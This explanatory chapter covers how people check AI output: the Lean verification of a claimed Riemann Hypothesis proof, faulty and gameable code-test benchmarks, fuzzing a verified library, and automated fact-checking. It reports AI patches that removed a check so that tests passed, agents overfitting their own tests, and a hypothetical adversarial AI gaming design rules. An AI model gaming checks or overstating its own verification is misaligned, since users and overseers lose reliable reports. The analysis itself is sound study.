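Suppose that only 1 in 100 AI-written proofs of famous conjectures is genuine and that the checker passes all the genuine ones. If it also passes 1 in 10,000 of the false ones, the formula from the first section gives a proof that passes a 99% chance of being right. If models learn to exploit bugs and the checker passes 1 in 100 false proofs, that chance drops to about 50%. These rates are invented, but they show why a surprising result needs several up-to-date kernels, while one is enough for a routine theorem, which is very likely true to begin with.

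### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, four months after the Collatz episode, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the spread of the primes to the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which have a "real part" and an "imaginary part". Riemann proposed that all of these inputs except the negative even numbers have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the count of primes stays very close to a known estimate.

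Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, along with a Lean project of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The project is about seven times the size of the Mathlib library, and only one of its files contains comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes passages from the note in which Alpöge says he guided the work towards a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument about a simpler, related problem. That argument uses a calculus technique that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times'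 *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's part and that his summary of it "might make zero sense".

The author didn't fully understand the argument, and his employer's shares had started trading the day before, so readers had little reason to accept the claim on his word. Almost all the reason to believe him comes from checks that other people could run.

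The first of these concerned the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge did not have to write his own. In essence, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The arrows mean "implies" and ¬ means "not". The statement means that for every complex number s, if zeta is zero at s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires functions like this to have a value everywhere. The rounding that spoiled Tao's inequality does not affect the 1/2 here, because the real part of s is not restricted to whole numbers.

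### How others checked it

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement declaring "full confidence" in the proof and certifying that the formal statement was also correct, according to Mint (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement.

Nine days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. The table compares them with the checks in the joint statement, as Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* describes them.

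| Buzzard's question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | The proof uses Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
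| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

The exported proof contained no executable code, so a malicious program hidden in the original files could not have interfered with the checkers.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which is strong protection against another Collatz episode. (ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* credits nanoda with the same guarantee, but Mint's account of the joint statement names only the other two.) This guarantee still depends on trusting the program that checked those formal proofs. Kurt Gödel also showed that a consistent logic as powerful as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker for Lean is sound has to assume something beyond Lean's logic.

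Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. He compiled every file without errors and found that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to Head Topics, the checker nanoda accepted the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit but passed when he raised it. Someone also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got a byte-for-byte identical export of more than 61 billion bytes. As of 22 November, two further runs with the official kernel had not finished, though that kernel had already accepted each file separately.

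Sutherland also tested whether the proof leads to other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps check Mathlib's definition, because some of those derivations would probably fail if it were subtly wrong. He told Scientific American that the chance of something being amiss was "approximately zero", Xataka reports.

The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Sutherland's checks included that version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A reader who needs the generalised result would need to rely on Sutherland's log.

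### Shorter versions and a claimed refutation

Alpöge wrote that a prose version of the proof would exceed 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he admitted that it was a joke. The real draft was about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The joke did not affect the Lean code, but it shows that checking a formal proof does little to confirm anything else its author writes.

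Volunteers who tried to trim the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it, while the rest built the mathematical tools the argument needed. Deleting unused code would have shortened it by only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof with Claude instead. On 25 November they released a version of about 300,000 lines for readers and a compact one of about 76,000. ITHome reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, whereas a computer with 12 processor cores can build the new version in one or two hours. This makes independent checking much easier. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors.

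Another group's extension of the result shows why listing the axioms matters. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had applied the method to a wider family of functions. An independent check found that the code compiled but used three extra axioms, which Axiom Math had openly declared. These axioms represent theorems from published papers, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that someone still has to confirm that each one matches its theorem exactly. Until then, the extension is weaker than the original result, even though Lean accepts both.

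A claimed refutation also spread widely on social media, before and after the joint statement. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that experts still think the proof has held up. A reader who can't follow the mathematics can still ask which part of the verification a critic disputes. Lean has already checked the steps, so a critic has to find a fault in the statement, the axioms or the checkers. According to Root.cz, critics had raised some minor technical points by 1 December but had not substantiated any fatal error.

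### Whether an unread proof is knowledge

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet, ENTER.CO reports. Some mathematicians doubt that such a proof gives them what they want from mathematics.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made this objection long before language models, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which was mainly about proofs that software is correct. They argued that a proof on paper doesn't settle a theorem by itself. Mathematicians come to believe the theorem as they read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. In their view, nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs that computers check, so those proofs could not earn the same trust.

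Alpöge's code had been through none of this when he released it. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. 14ymedio's *Un matemático de Anthropic asegura haber solucionado uno de los Problemas* reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have prepared a clearer account first. Both complaints are about what an author owes to colleagues and would apply even if the proof were flawless.

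The objection looks weaker as an argument about whether the theorem is true, because human readers are not very reliable at checking long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014. For a proof of this kind, a kernel's check of every step is better evidence than a review by people who can't check every step.

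Kernel checking and human reading also fail in different ways, so human readers are still useful. Several kernels may share a design flaw, and all of them take the definitions as given. A number theorist who understands the argument might notice that it would also prove something known to be false. On the day of the announcement, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was already "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. He was still cautious about whether a Lean proof establishes the statement people have in mind.

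On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released his own proof for the same problem, a 940-page manuscript that took him almost 12 years. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. Specialists can already read it and learn from it, but for now the other proof, which they can't read, gives them much better grounds for believing the theorem.

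How much that matters depends on what someone wants to do with the theorem. Mathematicians have proved many results that hold if the generalised hypothesis is true. One concerns Miller's test, a fast test for primes that looks for a small number which proves that n is not prime. If the generalised hypothesis is true, every odd n that is not prime has such a number no larger than 2 × (ln n)². The 21-digit number in the first section would therefore need at most about 4,300 trials. A programmer who relies on that limit needs the hypothesis to be true, but understanding why it is true would not make the test more reliable.

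Mathematicians usually want a proof to be valid and also to explain why the theorem is true, because the reasons can suggest how to prove the next one. For the Riemann hypothesis, the reasons may matter more than the theorem itself, since many people already assumed that Riemann was right. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

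Formalizing a proof can make it easier to understand, because people can simplify it without the risk of introducing an unnoticed error. Whenever Sernau's team replaced an argument with a shorter one, Lean could confirm that the new version still proved the theorem. Volunteers started this work within days for a famous theorem, although De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had thought nobody would do it for a computer-checked proof. An obscure lemma that a chatbot proves for one user will probably never get such attention.

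The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the problem, requires more than a valid proof. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one "of historic significance" but said it had drawn up its rules "in a pre-AI era". By early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

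Several people are now writing the explanation that Alpöge left out. Rubinstein, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, has divided the argument into 15 steps in a 265-page draft. The draft still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody has independently reviewed either account in full.

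The kernel checks only the Lean code, and a model can describe a valid formal proof wrongly in prose. When a chatbot gives a user a Lean proof and a paragraph about why the theorem holds, the paragraph may contain an error stated confidently, even if the proof passes every check.

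## Running code, writing tests and proving programs correct

The quickest way to check code from a chatbot, such as a spreadsheet formula or a short script, is to run it. Running it shows only what the code outputs for the input you gave it, not whether that output is right.

### A function that passes three tests

Suppose the company whose handbook allows parental leave after 12 months of service wants to automate the calculation. Someone in human resources asks a chatbot for a Python function that counts an employee's full months of service, and gets this:

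```python
def months_of_service(start, today):
    return (today.year - start.year) * 12 + today.month - start.month
```

She tries it on three pairs of dates for which she can easily work out the answer. These are the first three rows of the table.

| Start date | Today | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 January 2025 | 1 June 2025 | 5 | 5 |
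| 10 May 2024 | 20 May 2026 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 January 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 11 | 12 |

All three pass, so she starts using the function. She didn't think of a case like the one in the fourth row. The function ignores the day of the month, so it counts this employee's 12th month as complete 15 days too early, and the company approves leave that its rule doesn't allow.

The function is wrong whenever today's day of the month is lower than the start date's, which is true of almost half of all pairs of dates. Three pairs picked at random would have had about an 86% chance of including at least one that the function gets wrong. The tests missed the error because people tend to pick tidy dates, for which the answer is obvious.

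Some cases have no correct answer yet. If an employee starts on 31 January, she could complete her first month on 28 February or on 1 March. The handbook doesn't specify which, so nobody can write a test for it until the company decides.

### Testing without knowing the answer

A test compares a program's output with an expected result. Software researchers call the source of that expected result an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker wrote about it in 1982, in a paper on programs she called "non-testable" because working out what they should return is impossible or impractical. Many people who ask a chatbot for code have this problem. For example, someone who needs a script to analyse 10,000 survey replies doesn't already know the result, so they have nothing to compare the script's output with.

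Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that running more tests doesn't solve the problem, because the expected results can still be wrong. Human judgement is not always reliable either. In one experiment they review, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches (changes meant to fix a program), and all five agreed on only 118 of them.

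A user who doesn't know the right answer may still know a property it must have. For example, a full month lasts at least 28 days. The function above breaks this rule when it returns 1 for 20 January and 5 February, which are only 16 days apart. A computer can try thousands of random dates and report any that break the rule. This is called property-based testing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a free Python tool for this, and estimates in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about a million developers use it.

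The choice of random inputs matters, because the function never breaks the 28-day rule when the dates are a year or more apart, even though it is still wrong almost half the time. Even very weak properties can be useful. Wu and colleagues describe a tool called Opad that checks only for crashes and memory errors, which no correct program should have. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled as wrong.

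Another approach is to compare the program with a slower one that is simple enough to trust. To count months of service, the simple program could step through the calendar one day at a time and add one whenever the day of the month matches that of the start date. It returns 11 for the fourth row of the table. The user can run both programs on thousands of dates and look at any dates where the results differ.

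A disagreement between two programs does not show which one is wrong. In a study that Wu and colleagues review, automatic comparison with developers' fixes flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of the flagged patches turned out to be wrong. The other six were false alarms, partly because the program was never meant to handle some of the generated inputs.

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship to each other. If a chatbot writes a loan calculator, the monthly payment on $200,000 should be twice the payment on $100,000 at the same interest rate and term. A user can check this without knowing what either payment should be. But a calculator that applies the annual interest rate every month would pass this test, because both payments would be too high by the same factor.

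### Tests that reject correct code

Most of the evidence on how often tests mislead people comes from benchmarks for AI coding systems. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks it to write a patch. The model succeeds if its patch passes tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, which the model never sees. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that experts screened for faulty tests, so its tests should be better than most users could write.

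OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for something outside the task, such as three bugs in a mathematics function when the description covered only one.

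The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests cause failures, so they were bound to be more common in this group. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full 500, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may include others. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to compare each task's description with its tests. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the tests checked for things the description didn't require.

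OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review classed 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 that way. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. An independent audit, described in a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, and Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 35%. These audits did not all count the same faults.

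When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests on the tasks they had flagged, 61% of 2,186 patches that had previously failed passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since looser tests miss more errors. Even so, a user whose code fails a test should check what the test requires before asking a chatbot to rewrite the code.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also pass incorrect code, which is a greater risk for someone who relies on a pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

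They then had a model write tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The model found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the patches that passed were wrong. The true figure could be much higher if many of the 51 undecided patches are also wrong.

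One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a setting called "evaluate" was off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error that imaginary coordinates are not allowed, even though the point had none. The AI system's patch made SymPy skip the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error and the tests passed, but SymPy would now also accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

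In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a model to write stronger tests for the same benchmark. The model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed before. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

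In one problem from the web framework Django, a fix had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed that would fail if the password was a number. The researchers also inspected 100 of the rejected patches by hand. In 47 the logic was wrong, and 35 handled the main case but not the unusual ones. The months function also handles only the main case, so people who check AI-written code should probably spend most of their effort on unusual inputs.

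The new tests were also faulty for 53 of the 500 problems, because they required details of the developers' own fix that a correct alternative might lack. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. If they had dropped the 53 problems instead, the new tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

On these estimates, about 10% to 20% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Professional developers wrote those tests, and they already had a correct fix to compare against. A chatbot user who writes three tests will probably miss more errors.

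The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which correcting how SWE-bench's software read the test log changed the verdict on 79 patches in the Verified set. An older setup for repairing PHP, a programming language, used the patched version of PHP to help judge its own tests.

### Programs that check mathematical answers

A program written to check answers to a single problem can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Some unsolved mathematical problems require finding an object, such as a graph or a formula, that a program can check. Epoch AI reviews two benchmarks built from such problems.

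HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. A match is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth away from a whole number, so a check to 11 decimal places would wrongly accept that whole number as its exact value. A model could also pass by copying the known number into its answer, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject answers that do this, though that language model can also make mistakes.

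The other benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026, its organisers removed two problems because their checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

These programs also can't show that the answer is "no", because if no graph has the required properties, there is nothing to submit. The organisers of FrontierMath: Open Problems estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems can't be solved in the required form. Epoch AI says it asks for Lean proofs in its collection of Erdős problems partly because a model can then prove that a conjecture is false.

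### When one model writes the code and the tests

Coding agents, models that edit files and run programs on their own, usually write tests for their own code and report that everything passes. If an agent has misunderstood the request, its tests are likely to contain the same mistake. An agent that takes "months of service" to mean the difference between two calendar months would write a test expecting 12 for the fourth row of the table, and the faulty function would pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure. A second agent can help, but less so if it reads the first agent's code or explanation, because it may then adopt the same interpretation.

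Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write solutions to standard programming tasks and kept the faulty ones. The same models then wrote tests, either from the task description alone or after producing the faulty code. Tests written from the description detected 25% of the faults, while those written after the code detected about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

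Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers kept the fault that was hardest to detect for each task. The comparison still supports an easy precaution. Before asking for the code, a user can open a new chat, paste in only the task description, and ask for tests.

Letting a model revise its code until it passes its own tests can make those tests less informative. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed model-generated tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the developers' hidden tests. Wu and colleagues report that after the model revised its patches, the number that passed the generated tests rose by 22, but the number of those that failed the hidden tests rose by 14. Most of the extra passes were therefore false. GPT-4o's results were similar.

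These models are old, but writing good tests remains difficult. Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 619 tasks runs model-written tests on a large collection of patches. The best system wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix for 59.3% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one for only 9.2%. The second standard is demanding, because each task has about 130 patches on average, but the tests clearly worked much better on the developers' fix than on other patches.

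In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave each agent sequences of 20 requests from the histories of real projects, where each request built on the code the agent had already written. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agents never saw the results.

The agents completed about 95% of requests that they received one at a time, but at the end of a series the code passed all the hidden tests only 51% of the time. Small error rates add up, because if each request has an independent 5% chance of failing, 20 requests all succeed only 36% of the time. Undetected errors also made later requests about twice as likely to fail.

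The agents typically stopped when their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. A coding agent's assurance that it has reviewed its own work is therefore, by itself, very weak evidence that the work is correct.

When the researchers told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and let it try once more, the share of successful series rose from 51% to 59%. In a separate comparison, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their errors after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. A user who finds an error should therefore give the agent the exact dates or numbers that produced it.

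### Programs proved to meet a specification

A proof can cover inputs that nobody will ever test. Someone first writes a specification, and a person or model then writes a proof that the program meets it for every allowed input. A proof assistant such as Lean checks the proof.

The specification can leave something out, just as a formal statement of a theorem can. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contains the same items as the input.

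A larger example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing files. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib into Lean, passed its test suite and proved the new version correct. The result is called lean-zip. At the time of the experiment described below, one of its main theorems was that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. A later version lets the user set the size limit.

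Testing could not establish this for so many inputs, but the theorem covers less than the word "correct" suggests. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. Other proofs in lean-zip cover parts of the compression format. But this theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, and people often open files from strangers, which may not have been compressed with lean-zip.

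kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs to make it fail. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the attack would not know that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran lean-zip more than 105 million times.

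The fuzzing found two faults. The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used this number without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve that much memory. Nobody had written a specification for this part of the program, so no proof was wrong.

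The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. The largest value this sum can take is 2^64 − 1, after which counting starts again at zero. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum therefore becomes 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more data than would fit, which can corrupt other parts of memory.

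This fault affected every version of Lean at the time. It differs from the kernel bugs in the previous section, which allowed Lean to accept false proofs. Here the program could misbehave even if the proofs were valid, because the runtime is part of the trusted base.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, whereas older zlib-type programs written in C have had many. The proofs may not be the only reason, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified code, and the archive code, which had no proofs, had no memory errors of its own either. The agent also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so this was a weaker test of whether lean-zip's output was correct.

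An earlier study that kirancodes.me cites separates the two effects better. In 2011, researchers generated random programs to test CompCert, a partly verified compiler for C. They found errors in the unverified part but none in the verified part that optimises code.

Lean's developers now run LeanEval, a public leaderboard that includes software verification problems. According to Epoch AI, a solution counts only if it passes comparator, the strictest of Lean's standard checks. The statement to prove is therefore fixed in advance, so a high score would show that models can prove a given specification but not that they can write a complete one. For a user who asks a chatbot for a "verified" program, the specification is the part to read most carefully, and a plain list of what it leaves out may be more useful than the proof.

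### Where the proof meets the physical world

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, but not about how a physical computer will behave when it runs the program. For example, a proof could show that an insulin pump's software never orders more than a set dose. Knowing that the pump delivers that dose also requires measurements to check that its motor works and that its sensor reads blood sugar correctly.

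Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues against relying on proof to make AI safe. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world, and says each step from one to the next is difficult. Some researchers propose to prove that an AI system is safe according to a mathematical model of the world. He thinks this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world closely enough.

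Hatfield-Dodds's strongest example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Nobody knows what all of the DNA in the human body does, so nobody could write a specification of "safe" for the machines to prove. Hatfield-Dodds jokes that writing one would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The arithmetic in a proof can differ from the arithmetic a computer does. Computers usually store decimals approximately, so in Python 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proofs about large AI models are useless if they treat such numbers as exact. It also argues that the models are far too large for current verification tools.

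Supporters of formal guarantees reply that most of what they want to prove is much more ordinary. Engineers already have precise rules for designing bridges, based on long experience with materials and loads. Software could check a proof that a new design follows every rule, and a town could rerun that check without trusting the engineer or the AI system that produced the design. Parts will still fail, but engineers can measure how often and use those measurements to prove limits on the risk.

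They also argue that testing is a poor defence against attackers. Tests can estimate how often a program will fail in ordinary use if the test inputs resemble real ones, but an attacker looks for the rare input that makes it fail. Hardly anyone would create lean-zip's 156-byte archive by accident, but it is easy to make on purpose. A proof can rule out every attack of a defined kind, however rare. This is a strong reason to verify software that handles files from strangers, although the attack on lean-zip succeeded against a part that nobody had thought to specify.

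The argument is weaker for physical designs. The rules for bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI system with the opposite goal could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses, and a proof that the design follows the rules would not reveal the flaw.

It is also hard to decide how much detail a model of the world should include. In 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A proof based on an ordinary circuit diagram of the ship would not have covered the accident, because the diagram assumes that the power sources work. A model detailed enough to include every way a generator can fail would be far too complex to prove anything about.

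The two sides agree about more than these examples suggest. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, and supporters accept that proofs can't prevent physical failures. A buyer told that a product is "formally verified" should ask which part the proof covers and what it assumes about the rest. The insulin pump's manufacturer should be able to supply the proof about the software and test records for the motor and sensor.

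## Automated fact-checking of prose

Most of what chatbots write is neither a theorem nor a program, and people usually check it by comparing it with a source. Automated fact-checkers do this with a language model and a search engine. They judge short statements instead of whole sentences, because a sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

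### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes this:

> Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He published his general theory of relativity in 1915 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics for it in 1922. He was the greatest scientist of his century.

The software first splits the paragraph into atomic claims, which it can judge one at a time:

1. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. He was born in 1879.
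3. He published his general theory of relativity in 1915.
4. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics.
5. He won it for that theory.
6. He won it in 1922.
7. He was the greatest scientist of his century.

Claim 5 is false. Einstein won the prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. A careless split could drop the words "for it" and keep only claims 4 and 6 from that part of the sentence, so the false claim would never reach the search engine.

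Most of these claims don't make sense alone, so a model replaces "he", "it" and "that theory" with what they refer to. *FactReasoner* (2025) instructs the model to leave factual errors as they are. Otherwise it might correct a claim to say that Einstein won the prize for the photoelectric effect, just as models translating altered proofs into Lean often restored the original numbers. The model can also make a claim too general, such as "Einstein won the prize for his work in physics", which would pass because it is true.

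Next, the software selects the claims it can check. It should leave out claim 7, which is an opinion. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey, notes that models sometimes mistake sarcasm and rhetorical questions for factual claims, and miss claims that a text only implies. Models can also miss every claim in a text. In a test for *VeriFastScore* (2025), GPT-4o had to extract and check claims in a single step, and it found nothing to check in about 29% of cases.

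The software then searches for evidence. A search for "Einstein Nobel Prize general relativity" will return many biographies that contain all those words, whether or not they connect the prize with the theory. Claim 6 is awkward for a different reason, because Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922 and the pages mention both years. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of evidence that a model can easily misread.

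A model now reads the evidence and judges each claim. In an example from *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), a system accepted a 2022 estimate of 53.52% as close enough to support a claim of 52% for 2020. The claim may be right, and the system had other data too, but a figure for one year does not establish the figure for another. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends on how the software arranges the evidence in the model's input.

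Some systems have a model summarise the source pages before judging a claim, which can add errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given.

Finally, the software combines the verdicts:

score = supported claims ÷ claims checked

Here five of the six checkable claims are true, so the score should be 83%. If the split had left out claim 5, the score would have been 100%. Splitting too finely also distorts the score. Four extra claims as trivial as "Einstein published a theory" would raise it to 90%.

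### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore, a method developed by Min and colleagues, set the pattern for later systems. They asked three AI products for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 71.5% in those from Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

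Min and colleagues then automated the checking. Their software finds relevant passages in Wikipedia and prompts a model to label the claim true or false based on them. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the software's average score and the freelancers', not the share of claims it misjudged. Random labels would have given ChatGPT's biographies a score of 50%, within 8.3 points of the freelancers' figure, even though about half the labels would have been wrong.

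ChatGPT was the better of the two models tested at judging individual claims, but most of its errors were accepting claims it should have rejected. It therefore scored ChatGPT's biographies too high, at 65.1%. Without any passages to check against, it scored them at 90.1%.

In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, a system that checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE writes up to five search queries for each claim and judges the claim from the results. SAFE's verdicts matched those of Min and colleagues' freelancers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements themselves and decided SAFE was right in 76.

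If that proportion holds for all the disagreements, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of the claims, plus any that both it and the freelancers got wrong. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the freelancers because they had used only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the web.

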